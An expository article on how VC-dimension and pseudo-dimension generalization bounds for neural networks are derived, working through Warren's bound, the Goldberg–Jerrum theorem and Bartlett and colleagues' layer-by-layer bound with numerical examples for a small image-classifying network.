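# Pseudo-dimension and VC-style generalization bounds for neural networks: how they are derived and how they grow with network size

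## What the VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function fits a collection of examples, but its users also want it to do well on new examples. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A generalization bound is a theorem giving an upper limit on this gap that holds with high probability.

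The oldest bounds of this kind for neural networks rest on a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. They related the generalization gap to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a whole number that measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no classifiers is. The pseudo-dimension extends the idea to functions with real-valued outputs. According to the doctoral thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), Pollard essentially defined it in 1984 and Haussler named it in 1992. For the networks in common use, both dimensions grow with the number of parameters, and usually with the number of layers too. Since large networks often have more parameters than training examples, many people hold that counting parameters gives the worst dependence on network size of any method. Checking that claim requires knowing exactly what the two dimensions measure.

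### The running network

A feedforward network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

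For example, a network can classify whether the handwritten digit in a 28 by 28 greyscale image is even. Its input is the 784 pixel values. It has two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 100 ReLU units each, and one output unit without an activation function, which produces a score. The answer is "yes" when the score is above 0. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights and a bias, so that layer has 100 × 785 = 78,500 parameters. The second hidden layer has 100 × 101 = 10,100, and the output unit has 101.

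For such a network, W is the number of parameters (weights and biases), L the number of layers counting the output layer, U the number of units, and h the number of units per hidden layer. Here W = 88,701, L = 3, U = 201 and h = 100. Throughout, n is the number of training examples, and m is the number of points in a counting argument, which is unrelated to n.

### Why a bound must cover every function at once

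The theory assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Its training error is the fraction of the n training examples that it mislabels.

For a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, the training error behaves like the frequency of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 examples, the probability of a difference above 0.02 is less than one in a thousand.

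Training violates the condition because it picks the classifier after looking at the data. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random and are tested on ten examples. Each one gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. Choosing the classifier with the lowest training error will then usually give one with a training error of 0 and a true error of one half. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each classifier separately, but it does not apply to the one chosen for its low training error.

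The standard remedy is uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. Training returns a function from the class, so a bound that holds for all of them holds for that one, regardless of how the training algorithm works. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a generalization bound as an upper bound on the largest discrepancy between the two errors over the whole class, for every data distribution.

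If the class has only K functions, uniform convergence follows from adding up K failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

√((ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

This formula applies to the example network if a computer stores each of its 88,701 parameters in 32 bits. There are then at most K = 2^(32 × 88,701) different networks, and ln K is about 1.97 million. The formula gives a gap of 0.1 with about 98 million training examples.

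This is a crude form of parameter counting, since ln K is proportional to W whatever values the weights take. The formula counts functions that no training run would ever return, because uniform convergence must hold over the whole class. It also counts two networks separately when they differ only in the last bit of one weight and agree on every image they will ever be given. Counting only the functions' distinct behaviors on a finite set of points avoids this duplication.

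### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

A binary classifier assigns m fixed inputs a string of m zeros and ones, called a labeling. A class of classifiers, even an infinite one, can produce at most 2^m labelings of these inputs. The growth function of the class is the largest number of distinct labelings it can produce on m points, over all choices of the points. If the class produces all 2^m labelings of some set of m points, it shatters that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, or infinity if it can shatter arbitrarily large sets.

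A simple example is a threshold on a line, which labels a number x with 1 if x > θ and with 0 otherwise, where θ is the only parameter. The threshold can fall to the left of all m points, between two neighbors, or to the right of all of them, so there are m + 1 labelings. The class shatters a single point because it can give that point either label. Two points get only three of the four possible labelings, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0. The VC dimension is therefore 1. For ten points the growth function is 11, while there are 1,024 possible labelings.

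An affine classifier in the plane labels a point (x₁, x₂) with 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. Geometrically, it draws a straight line and labels one side 1. Place three points at the corners of a triangle. A line far away gives all three the same label, which can be 0 or 1. For each corner, some line separates it from the other two, and either side can be the one with label 1. That makes 2 + 6 = 8 labelings, so the class shatters the triangle. (It cannot shatter three points in a row, but the definition only asks for one set that works.)

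For any four points in the plane, there is a labeling that no line can produce. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can label it 1 and the others 0, because a half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle. Otherwise the points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No line can then label the ends of one diagonal 1 and the ends of the other 0, because the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. So the VC dimension is 3.

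Anthony and Bartlett (2009) derive the growth function of an affine classifier for any number of inputs in *Neural Network Learning*. In the plane, such a classifier can produce at most 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four points, and at most 92 of the 1,024 labelings of ten. With d inputs, its VC dimension is d + 1, which is also its number of parameters. A single unit that takes the 784 pixels of the running example as input therefore has VC dimension 785.

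The dimension matters because it marks the point where the growth function changes character. Up to the VC dimension the growth function equals 2^m; beyond it, the growth is only polynomial in m. Polynomial growth is slow enough for uniform convergence to survive. Up to a logarithmic factor, the generalization gap is at most of the order of

√(VC dimension / n)

for every function in the class and every data distribution. The exact inequality, with its constants, matters only when a number has to come out at the end. The square root means that halving the guaranteed gap takes about four times as much data. If the VC dimension is infinite, Petersen and Zech cite a matching negative result: no learning algorithm can reliably come close to the best possible error for every distribution.

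The dimension equals the number of parameters in the affine example, but not in general. Petersen and Zech give the class that labels a number x with 1 when sin(wx) ≥ 0. It has one parameter, w, but infinite VC dimension, because one can choose arbitrarily many points such that every labeling of them is matched by some w. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, makes a related observation about networks whose weights are all computed from a short code. If the map from code to weights may be arbitrary, a code of one number can reproduce everything the full network can do, but if the map is affine, the length of the code limits the pseudo-dimension. A parameter count is therefore informative only when the output depends on the parameters in a sufficiently tame way. The activation function determines how tame this dependence is and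 what the count then implies about the dimension. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that sample complexity is finite for a very broad family of activation functions, which excludes those that oscillate forever, such as the sine on the whole line.

### The pseudo-dimension

Some tasks, such as predicting a price, use a network's real-valued output directly. These outputs become binary labels only once a threshold is chosen, and the definition of pseudo-dimension uses a separate threshold for each point. Given m points x₁, …, x_m and thresholds r₁, …, r_m, a function f labels the i-th point 1 if f(x_i) > r_i and 0 otherwise. The class pseudo-shatters the points if, for some single choice of thresholds, its functions produce all 2^m labelings. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class pseudo-shatters.

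Straight lines f(x) = ax + b on the real axis have pseudo-dimension 2. Given any two distinct points and a threshold at each, a line can pass above or below the thresholds in all four combinations. This is impossible with three points. If the middle threshold lies on or above the segment joining the outer two, no line passes above the middle threshold and below both outer ones. If it lies below that segment, no line passes below the middle threshold and above both outer ones.

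The pseudo-dimension can also be defined by treating the threshold as an input. Each function f gives a binary classifier on pairs (x, t) that outputs 1 if f(x) > t and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-dimension of the original class equals the VC dimension of the class of these classifiers, because pseudo-shattering the points x_i with thresholds r_i is the same as shattering the pairs (x_i, r_i).

### Why one dimension will do for networks

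This reformulation requires only a small change to a neural network. The output unit of the running network computes a weighted sum plus a bias. If it also receives t as an input with weight −1, it computes f(x) − t, which is positive exactly when f(x) exceeds t. The extra input is needed because the thresholds differ from point to point; a single shared threshold could be absorbed into the output bias.

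This argument proves a theorem in Anthony and Bartlett that the pseudo-dimension of a network is at most the VC dimension of a slightly larger network with yes-or-no output. Their general version adds an input, a threshold unit and two parameters. When the output unit is linear, as it is here, it can replace the added threshold unit, so one extra input and one extra weight are enough. The network in the running example then has 785 inputs and 88,702 parameters. Setting every threshold to 0 shows that the pseudo-dimension is also at least the VC dimension of the original network.

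Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, cite the theorem for an outright equality between the two dimensions of the same network. Read literally, that is a little too strong. Consider a network with one input, one ReLU unit and an output unit:

f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b) + c.

Such a function is monotone, so the points where it is positive form a half-line, the whole line or the empty set, and the VC dimension is 2. But the network pseudo-shatters the points 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2, so its pseudo-dimension is at least 3. The constants 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 give four of the eight patterns of values above and below the thresholds. Functions that rise steeply, or are flat on one side of a kink and rise on the other, give the other four.

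The bounds remain valid despite the discrepancy. They hold for every network with given values of W, L and U, including the one with the extra input, so replacing W by W + 1 turns a bound on the VC dimension into a bound on the pseudo-dimension. For the running network, this changes W by about one part in 90,000. The equality is therefore a safe shorthand for these bounds, and it lets us do all the counting with yes-or-no outputs.

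### Bounds that look at the weights

Nothing so far depends on the size of the weights. The VC dimension allows weights of any size, so a bound based on it is the same for a network with tiny weights as for one with enormous ones. Bounds that do use the size of the weights need two more concepts.

A weight norm summarizes a layer's weight matrix as a single number. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The 2×2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 4 has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5.

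The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. A network also has a Lipschitz constant in its weights, defined the same way but with the input held fixed and the weights changing.

Three families of bounds come from these ingredients. Dimension-based bounds use W, L and U. Lipschitz-based bounds keep the weights within a fixed range and use the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights to replace the infinite class with a finite grid of networks. The size of this grid is a covering number. These bounds still depend on the number of parameters. In the version that Petersen and Zech prove, W multiplies everything, and the size of the weights enters only through a logarithm.

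Norm-based bounds can drop the parameter count altogether. They go back to *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …* (Bartlett, 1996), which showed that for a sigmoid network with small weights and a small squared error on the training data, performance on new data depends on the size of the weights, not their number. Later versions usually use margins, which measure how confidently a network classifies, and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. The drawback is that norms multiply from layer to layer, so a network whose weight matrices have norms well above 1 can have a small norm-based bound when it is shallow and a very large one when it is deep. Its parameter count grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

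## Counting the labelings that a set of parameters can produce

A network has infinitely many settings of its weights, so we can't find its growth function by trying them all. Instead, we fix m inputs and treat the weights as the variables. The label of each input is then the sign of a function of the weights, and the number of labelings is the number of sign combinations that these m functions can take together.

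Consider the classifiers that label a number x with 1 if wx + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, and take the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Their labels depend on the signs of w + b, 2w + b and 3w + b. Each of these expressions is zero along a line through the origin of the (w, b) plane, and the three lines cut the plane into six wedges, or cells. Two classifiers in the same cell agree on all three inputs, because each expression changes sign only across the line where it is zero. A classifier exactly on a line has the same labels as one in a neighboring cell. The class therefore produces six of the eight possible labelings. The missing ones are 010 and 101, which would require wx + b to change sign twice.

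### Warren's bound

The same picture holds for polynomials of higher degree, except that the zero sets (the places where the polynomials are zero) can be curved. Hugh Warren bounded the number of sign patterns in 1968. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, m polynomials of degree at most d in k variables, with k no larger than m, have at most

2(2emd/k)^k

sign patterns. Here e is about 2.718, and a pattern records for each polynomial whether it is positive or not.

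A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so m of them have at most md roots in total, which cut the line into at most md + 1 intervals. Warren's formula with k = 1 gives 4emd, which is about eleven times as many but also grows linearly in md. With two variables and degree 1, the zero sets are straight lines. Twenty lines cut the plane into at most 211 cells, while Warren's formula gives a bound of 5,911 patterns, out of 1,048,576 conceivable ones.

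Anthony and Bartlett obtain the formula for k variables by multiplying two bounds, each with exponent k. There are at most (em/k)^k ways to choose up to k of the m zero sets, and the intersection of the chosen sets has at most 2(2d)^k connected pieces.

Some patterns occur only on a zero set and not inside any cell. For example, the polynomials a and −a are both non-positive only at a = 0. Anthony and Bartlett deal with this by shifting the polynomials by tiny constants. The polynomials a − ε and −a − ε are both negative everywhere between −ε and ε, so the pattern now has its own cell. If the shift is small enough, no pattern disappears.

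Warren's bound is still routinely used. *MIRT* (2026), a paper on auctions in which a transformer scores the possible arrangements of a feed, applies it to comparisons between two scores. Within a suitable region of weight space, the difference between the scores is a single polynomial in the weights, so m comparisons require only m polynomials. Each has degree of order L.

### From the number of patterns to the dimension

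If a class shatters m points, it produces all 2^m labelings of them, so there must be at least 2^m sign patterns. But the number of sign patterns grows only polynomially in m, so m is bounded.

In the one-variable case, the condition is 2^m ≤ md + 1. It allows at most 1 point for degree 1, 13 points for degree 1,000, and 24 points for degree 1,000,000. Multiplying the degree by a thousand adds only about eleven points because each additional point doubles the number of patterns required. The cap does not apply to the sine class, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension, because sin(wx) has infinitely many zeros in w.

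With k variables, taking logarithms of 2^m ≤ 2(2emd/k)^k gives

m ≤ 1 + k·log₂(2ed) + k·log₂(m/k).

The exponent k has come down in front as a factor, while the degree has stayed inside the logarithm. The unknown m still appears on the right, but log₂(m/k) grows so slowly that it can add only a little. A lemma in Bartlett and colleagues solves the inequality. For degree 3 or more, the result is

m ≤ 1 + k·log₂(4ed·log₂(2ed)).

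For 100 parameters and degree 3, this is 704. It grows about tenfold, to 7,038, with 1,000 parameters of the same degree, but only to about 1,880 with 100 parameters and degree 3,000.

### The Goldberg–Jerrum theorem

So far each label has been the sign of a single polynomial. The output of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in its weights, because each unit can be switched on or off, but we can write the label as a combination of several polynomial tests.

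Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, proved a theorem for exactly this situation. Suppose a class has k real parameters, and a fixed formula built from "and", "or" and "not" gives the label of any input. Suppose also that the formula contains s distinct tests, each a polynomial equation or inequality of degree at most d. Then the VC dimension is at most

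2k·log₂(8eds).

The proof repeats the steps above with more polynomials. Take m points that the class shatters and insert them into the s tests. This leaves ms polynomials in the k parameters, and their signs determine all m labels. Since a test may be an equation, the count must distinguish positive, zero and negative. Goldberg and Jerrum therefore replace each polynomial p by the pair p + ε and p − ε, whose two signs reveal which of the three cases holds. Doubling the number of polynomials turns the constant 4e in their version of Warren's bound into 8e, and so

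m ≤ k·log₂(8eds) + k·log₂(m/k).

If m/k is at most 8eds, the second term is no larger than the first, and the theorem follows. If m/k were larger than that, m would have to be less than 2k·log₂(m/k), which is impossible once m/k is 4 or more, and 8eds is always above 21. (Warren's bound needs at least as many polynomials as variables. With fewer, m is below k and there is nothing to prove.)

Goldberg and Jerrum include unions of balls among their examples. A union of ten discs in the plane has 30 parameters, three for each disc, and a point lies in the union if it passes at least one of ten tests of degree 2. The theorem gives a VC dimension of at most 525. Goldberg and Jerrum also note a lower bound equal to the number of parameters, here 30, but did not know which bound was closer to the true value.

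A cruder method counts stored bits. If each of the k parameters takes up b bits, the VC dimension is at most kb, which is 2.84 million for the running network with 32-bit numbers. The theorem replaces the arbitrary b with a quantity that depends on the formula, and it holds for parameters of unlimited precision.

### A network with two ReLU units

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

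y = w₃·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₂x).

Two tests determine which units are on: w₁x > 0 and w₂x > 0. There are four cases.

| w₁x > 0 | w₂x > 0 | The label is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | never, since y = 0 |
| yes | no | w₃w₁x > 0 |
| no | yes | w₄w₂x > 0 |
| yes | yes | w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x > 0 |

The table is a Boolean formula with five distinct tests in four parameters. For fixed x, the tests have degree at most 2 in the weights, which is the only degree the proof uses. With k = 4, s = 5 and d = 2, the VC dimension is at most 8·log₂(80e) ≈ 62.

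The true value is 2. Without biases, y is one fixed multiple of x for all positive x and another for all negative x, so any two inputs with the same sign always get the same label. The theorem's bound is 31 times too large here because it allows for every arrangement of five quadratic tests, and the tests in this network are closely related.

Zhang proved a version for the pseudo-dimension in 2026, with the bound 2k·log₂(4eds). The threshold t of each point is a fixed number, like the point itself, so it adds no variable. The constant is 4e because Zhang writes every test as "p > 0". The proof then only has to distinguish positive from non-positive values, and a single downward shift of all the polynomials is enough for that. However, s counts every occurrence of a test in the formula, including repeats. In the toy network, each of the four cases has two on/off tests and one comparison of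 y with t, so s = 12 and the bound is 64, slightly worse than 62 despite the smaller constant.

The factor k in front counts the numbers that can vary freely. If the weights of a large network are affine functions of r freely chosen numbers, each test is still a polynomial of the same degree in those r numbers, and r replaces W. A short affine code therefore limits the pseudo-dimension of a much larger network. In *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, Pardo and Sebastián (2025) reached a similar result using algebraic geometry instead of Warren's theorem. They found that, over algebraically closed fields such as the complex numbers, the dimension of the parameter space bounds the VC dimension up to logarithmic factors.

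The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so a large number of tests adds little to it, but an exponential number adds a lot. A network with 200 hidden ReLU units has 2^200 on/off patterns, and the formula has a case for each. For the running example network, the logarithm in Zhang's bound is about 213, of which the patterns contribute 200, and the bound is about 38 million, or 425 per parameter. Bartlett and colleagues use this method to prove a bound of order WU. Going through the network layer by layer avoids writing out all the cases at once, and is simplest for threshold units.

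### Threshold units

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, counts the labelings that a network can produce when all its hidden units are threshold units.

A first-layer unit with v parameters (its weights and bias) is an affine classifier with VC dimension v, so it can produce at most (em/v)^v labelings of m fixed inputs. The bound (em)^v is larger but simpler. The units in the layer have separate weights, so the number of joint patterns for the whole layer is at most the product of their (em)^v bounds, which is em raised to the number of parameters in the layer.

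Now choose one of these joint patterns. The second layer then receives m fixed strings of zeros and ones. It makes no difference which first-layer weights produced them, so the tests in the second layer involve only the second layer's own weights. Its units are again affine classifiers on m fixed points, and the same count applies. Continuing to the output multiplies the figures for all the layers, and each parameter contributes one factor of em:

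2^m ≤ (em)^W, so m ≤ W·log₂(em).

Solving for m gives a VC dimension of order W log W. The number of layers does not appear because each parameter is counted once, in its own layer.

If the 200 hidden units of the running network were threshold units, the last inequality would bound the VC dimension by about 1.98 million, or 22 per parameter. Keeping the sharper bound (em/v)^v for each unit lowers this to about 1.08 million. Both results are below the 2.84 million from counting 32-bit settings, even though the weights here can be any real numbers. The 1.98 million bound would stay the same if the 88,701 parameters were spread over thirty layers.

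Anthony and Bartlett trace the W log W bound to Thomas Cover in 1968 and the proof in their book to Eric Baum and David Haussler in 1989. Bartlett and colleagues derive a bound of slightly smaller order, W log U, from their general theorem. In 1994 Wolfgang Maass constructed threshold networks whose VC dimension is at least of order W log W, so a better proof could not remove the logarithm.

Maass's result concerns particular architectures, however. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* ("Heaviside" is another name for the threshold activation) that the known constructions have either very few hidden layers or an extremely wide input and first hidden layer. A deep network with layers of equal width can have a much smaller VC dimension. For example, a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden layers of ten threshold units each has 109,931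 parameters. The ten units of the first layer draw ten lines, which divide the plane into at most 56 regions. All points in a region produce the same ten bits, which are all that the later layers receive, so they all get the same label. The VC dimension is therefore at most 56, however many layers follow.

This limit does not apply to the running network, since 100 units acting on 784 inputs can produce all 2^100 strings of bits. Kong and colleagues also show that the loss in narrow-input networks is easy to repair. If at least one unit in each hidden layer after the first also receives the original input, the VC dimension of a network with L hidden layers of width h rises to at least order Lh², provided the depth and width are not too small. The number of parameters is also of order Lh² when the width is at least the number of inputs.

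A ReLU unit outputs a real number instead of a single bit, and that number depends on the weights used to compute it. The tests in each later layer therefore also depend on the weights of earlier layers, so a weight near the input is counted again at every layer above it.

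## Deriving the bound for piecewise-linear units

As long as no unit switches on or off, the output of a ReLU network is a polynomial in its weights. Bartlett and colleagues use this to derive their upper bound. They fix m inputs and divide the weight space into cells within which each unit stays on or stays off for each input. They then bound the number of labelings within one cell using Warren's bound on sign patterns, and multiply by the number of cells. Dividing the space one layer at a time keeps the number of cells manageable.

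### Cutting weight space into cells

The one-unit network f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b) + c, with the inputs 1, 2 and 3, shows what a cell looks like. Whether the hidden unit is on depends on the signs of w + b, 2w + b and 3w + b, which, as before, divide the (w, b) plane into six cells. In the cell where the unit is off for input 1 and on for inputs 2 and 3, the three outputs are

c, v(2w + b) + c and v(3w + b) + c.

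These are polynomials of degree at most 2 in the four parameters, and their signs are the labels. A neighboring cell has different polynomials, but also three of them, of degree at most 2. The total number of labelings is therefore at most six times the largest number that a single cell allows.

The running network needs two rounds of cutting because it has two hidden layers. In the first layer, each of the 100 units computes a weighted sum for each of the m inputs. That makes 100m polynomials of degree 1 in the 78,500 first-layer parameters. Warren's bound limits their sign patterns, and so the number of cells, to

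2(2e·100m / 78,500)^78,500.

Inside one of these cells, a first-layer unit outputs either 0 or its weighted sum, and which of the two it is does not change. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its own weights and adds them up. Its input is therefore a polynomial of degree 2, and the variables are the parameters of both layers, 88,600 in all. There are again 100m such polynomials, so they cut the cell into at most

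2(2e·200m / 88,600)^88,600

smaller cells. The second-layer polynomials differ from one first-layer cell to the next, but the same limit holds in each, so the two limits multiply.

The output unit has no on/off switch, so in each of the smaller cells, the network's score for an input is a polynomial of degree 3 in all 88,701 parameters. Within a cell, the m scores can have at most 2(2e·3m / 88,701)^88,701 sign patterns, so each cell contributes at most that many labelings.

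In general, let k_i be the number of units in layer i, and W_i the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. The polynomials in layer i have degree i, and a network with L layers can produce at most

∏ 2(2e·m·i·k_i / W_i)^(W_i)

labelings of m inputs, where the product runs over the layers i = 1, …, L.

The count is loose because, for every cell, it includes every pattern that the next layer's polynomials could produce anywhere in weight space, although only those that occur inside the cell matter. It also covers networks with connections that skip layers, because skipping a layer can only lower the polynomials' degree.

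The same bound holds for the pseudo-dimension, because subtracting a fixed threshold from each input's score changes neither the degree nor the variables of the last polynomials.

### Solving for m

If the network can shatter the m inputs, the product is at least 2^m. To solve for m, Bartlett and colleagues first merge the factors with the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Write S for the sum W₁ + … + W_L, and R for k₁ + 2k₂ + … + L·k_L. Then

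2^m ≤ 2^L · (2e·m·R / S)^S.

The unknown m now appears on the right only inside a power with a fixed exponent, as it did for a single set of polynomials. For networks with more than two units, the solution is

m ≤ L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)).

(As before, the case with too few polynomials for Warren's bound is harmless: if m is smaller than S, it already satisfies the final inequality.)

For the running network, S = 78,500 + 88,600 + 88,701 = 255,801 and R = 100 + 200 + 3 = 303. The logarithm is 15.10, so the bound on the dimension is about 3.86 million, or 44 per parameter. Merging the three factors accounts for some of this, since solving the original inequality numerically with the factors kept separate gives about 3.31 million.

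Both figures are larger than the 2.84 million from counting 32-bit settings. The theorem's bound is about S/W times the logarithm per parameter, so it is smaller than the 32-bit count only for shallow networks. With a single hidden layer of 100 units, it is about 27 per parameter. But like the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem, the theorem holds for weights of unlimited precision.

To get the usual short form, note that each W_i is at most W, so S is at most LW. R is at most LU, and since U and L are no larger than W, the logarithm is of order log W. The VC dimension is therefore

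O(WL log W),

which means at most a constant times WL log W. Two earlier bounds were larger. Goldberg and Jerrum's 1995 paper implied one of order W², and Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir proved one of order WL log W + WL² in 1998. The newer proof closely follows the one from 1998. For the running network, W² is about 7.9 billion before any constant.

### Why depth enters, and which weights cost most

The same theorem covers threshold units, for which S = W. For the running network with threshold units, it gives a bound of 1.28 million, a third of the ReLU figure. The bound is smaller because the outputs of threshold units are constant within a cell, while the outputs of ReLU units still vary with the weights.

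Take a second-layer unit with weights v₁, …, v₁₀₀ and bias c, and suppose only the first two first-layer units are on for an input x. If they are threshold units, the second-layer unit receives

v₁ + v₂ + c,

and the first layer's weights have dropped out. If they are ReLU units, it receives

v₁(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂(w₂·x + b₂) + c,

which still changes as w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ move within the cell.

A parameter in layer j thus counts once for its own layer and once for each layer above it, or L − j + 1 times. In the running network, the 78,500 first-layer parameters count three times and contribute 235,500 of the 255,801 total. The 10,100 parameters in the second layer count twice, and the 101 in the output unit count once.

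Dividing S by W gives what Bartlett and colleagues call the effective depth. It is the sum, over all layers, of the share of the parameters at or before that layer, or equivalently the average number of times a parameter is counted in S. It lies between 1 and L, and it replaces L in the sharper form of the bound, which is of order (effective depth)·W log U. The running network has an effective depth of 2.88 out of a possible 3 because almost all its parameters are in the first layer. A ten-layer network with the same number of parameters in each layer has an effective depth of 5.5. If nearly all the parameters of a ten-layer network are in its output layer, its effective depth is close to 1 and depth barely increases the bound.

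This shows only that weights near the input contribute the most to the upper bound. Bartlett and colleagues see it as a sign that these weights also add more to the VC dimension itself. The networks they construct to show that the bound is nearly tight also have most of their parameters near the input.

Kong and colleagues test the explanation more cleanly by starting from threshold networks and adding one feature at a time. They first feed the original input to later layers, which gives a dimension of order Lh² up to a logarithm (L counts only the hidden layers here). Those layers then receive real numbers, but ones that do not depend on any weight. Kong and colleagues then add s linear units, which output their weighted sums unchanged, to each hidden layer except the last. The dimension becomes of order L²hs or Lh², whichever is larger, again up to a logarithm. With s proportional to h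 this is L²h², the same as for ReLU networks, even though the network's output is still piecewise constant.

The extra factor of depth therefore comes from real numbers that depend on the weights and pass from each layer to the next. A few units that pass on such numbers matter little in a wide, shallow network. For example, with one linear unit per layer, L²h exceeds Lh² only when there are more layers than units per layer.

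### What happens when the running network grows

The table applies the explicit theorem to the running network and two enlargements of it.

| Hidden layers | W | Effective depth | S | R | Bound on the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 88,701 | 2.88 | 255,801 | 303 | 3.86 million |
| 200, 200 | 197,401 | 2.79 | 551,601 | 603 | 8.95 million |
| 100, 100, 100 | 98,801 | 3.69 | 364,601 | 604 | 5.92 million |

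Doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by 2.23 and the bound by 2.32. These factors are close because the number of layers stays the same and the logarithm rises only from 15.1 to 16.2.

Adding the third hidden layer increases the number of parameters by 11% but the bound by 53%. S rises by 108,800. The new layer's 10,100 parameters are counted twice, which accounts for 20,200 of the increase. The other 88,600 comes from counting the parameters of the first two hidden layers one more time, because there is one more layer above them. In a network with a large input layer, each added layer therefore raises S by about the number of parameters the network already had, even if the new layer is narrow.

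### Units of higher degree, and the bound in terms of units

Some networks use activation functions made of curved polynomial pieces, such as the squared ReLU, max(0, x)². The partition works as before, but the degree of the polynomials grows much faster. A ReLU leaves the degree unchanged, and the next layer's weights raise it by one. A squared ReLU doubles the degree before the weights add one, so the degrees in successive layers are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

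The degree sits inside the logarithm, so exponential growth turns into one more factor of L. The bound becomes

O(WL² + WL log W).

This makes little difference at three layers, where the explicit theorem gives a bound of 3.99 million for the running network with squared ReLUs, 3% more than with ordinary ones. But with 29 hidden layers of 100 units, squared ReLUs raise the logarithm that multiplies S from 23 to about 49. *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (2026) adapts the method to the first and second derivatives of squared-ReLU networks, which matter when a network solves a differential equation.

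Bartlett and colleagues also prove a bound of order WU, with no separate mention of depth. They list the units so that each one receives input only from the inputs and from units earlier in the list. Once the states of the earlier units are known, a few polynomial tests settle the state of the next. For an activation function with p pieces of degree at most d, fewer than 2(1 + p)^U tests determine the label, and their degree is at most the larger of U + 1 and 2d^U. The Goldberg–Jerrum theorem then gives

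O(WU log((d + 1)p)).

The number of tests and their degree may both grow exponentially with U, but taking the logarithm reduces both to a factor of U. Curved pieces therefore do not add a power of depth to this bound.

This form is poor for ordinary wide networks. With explicit constants it gives about 59 million for the running network, and the more careful count in the previous section still gave 38 million. It helps when the layers are narrow: if every layer has h units, U is about Lh, so WU is smaller than WL² when h is smaller than L. For ReLU networks the gain is at most a factor of log W, and only when h is smaller than log W. *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) likewise finds this form most informative when the width is bounded and the depth is large.

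A class that approximates many different functions well must have a large dimension, so the activation function also limits what a network can approximate. *A general approximation lower bound in Lᵖ norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) shows this for networks with W weights and L layers. Up to logarithms, W limits accuracy for piecewise-constant units, LW for piecewise-linear units and W² for units of higher degree.

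### Mistakes in applying the theorem

The two theorems define p differently. In the layer-by-layer theorem, an activation function has p + 1 pieces, so p is the number of breakpoints, which is 1 for a ReLU. In the WU theorem, p is the number of pieces, which is 2 for a ReLU. Using p = 2 for a ReLU in the layer-by-layer theorem, where p multiplies R, raises the running network's bound from 3.86 million to 4.15 million, which is still valid but larger than necessary. The 4.15 million figure is correct for units that clip their input to the range from −1 to 1, because they have two breakpoints.

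Leaving out the biases has the opposite effect and makes the bound too low. The running network has 201 biases, and omitting them reduces S from 255,801 to 255,300. This lowers the bound by 0.2%, but the proof does not establish the lower value. The error is far larger in a network with one input, because half of the first layer's parameters are biases.

Leaving out the output layer is worse. Papers differ on whether L includes it, and summing W_i over only the hidden layers gives S = 167,100 for the running network, about a third too low. The output unit has only 101 parameters of its own, but the sign of its output depends on all 88,701 parameters in the network.

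Convolutional networks need a different count because they apply the same small filter at every position of an image, so many connections share one weight. *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) modifies the theorem for these networks by counting the weights used up to each layer. *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks* (Sepliarskaia, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) covers a broader family of networks that also share weights across other transformations, such as rotations.

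In their proof, a shared weight is a single variable however often the network uses it. However, a unit can be on at one position and off at another, so every position contributes its own polynomial. With r positions there are r times as many polynomials, and r appears inside the logarithm. They arrive at

L + 1 + 4S·log₂(8e·r·R),

where k_i in the definition of R is now the number of filters in layer i. (The theorem as they state it omits the layer index i from R, but their proof ends with it.)

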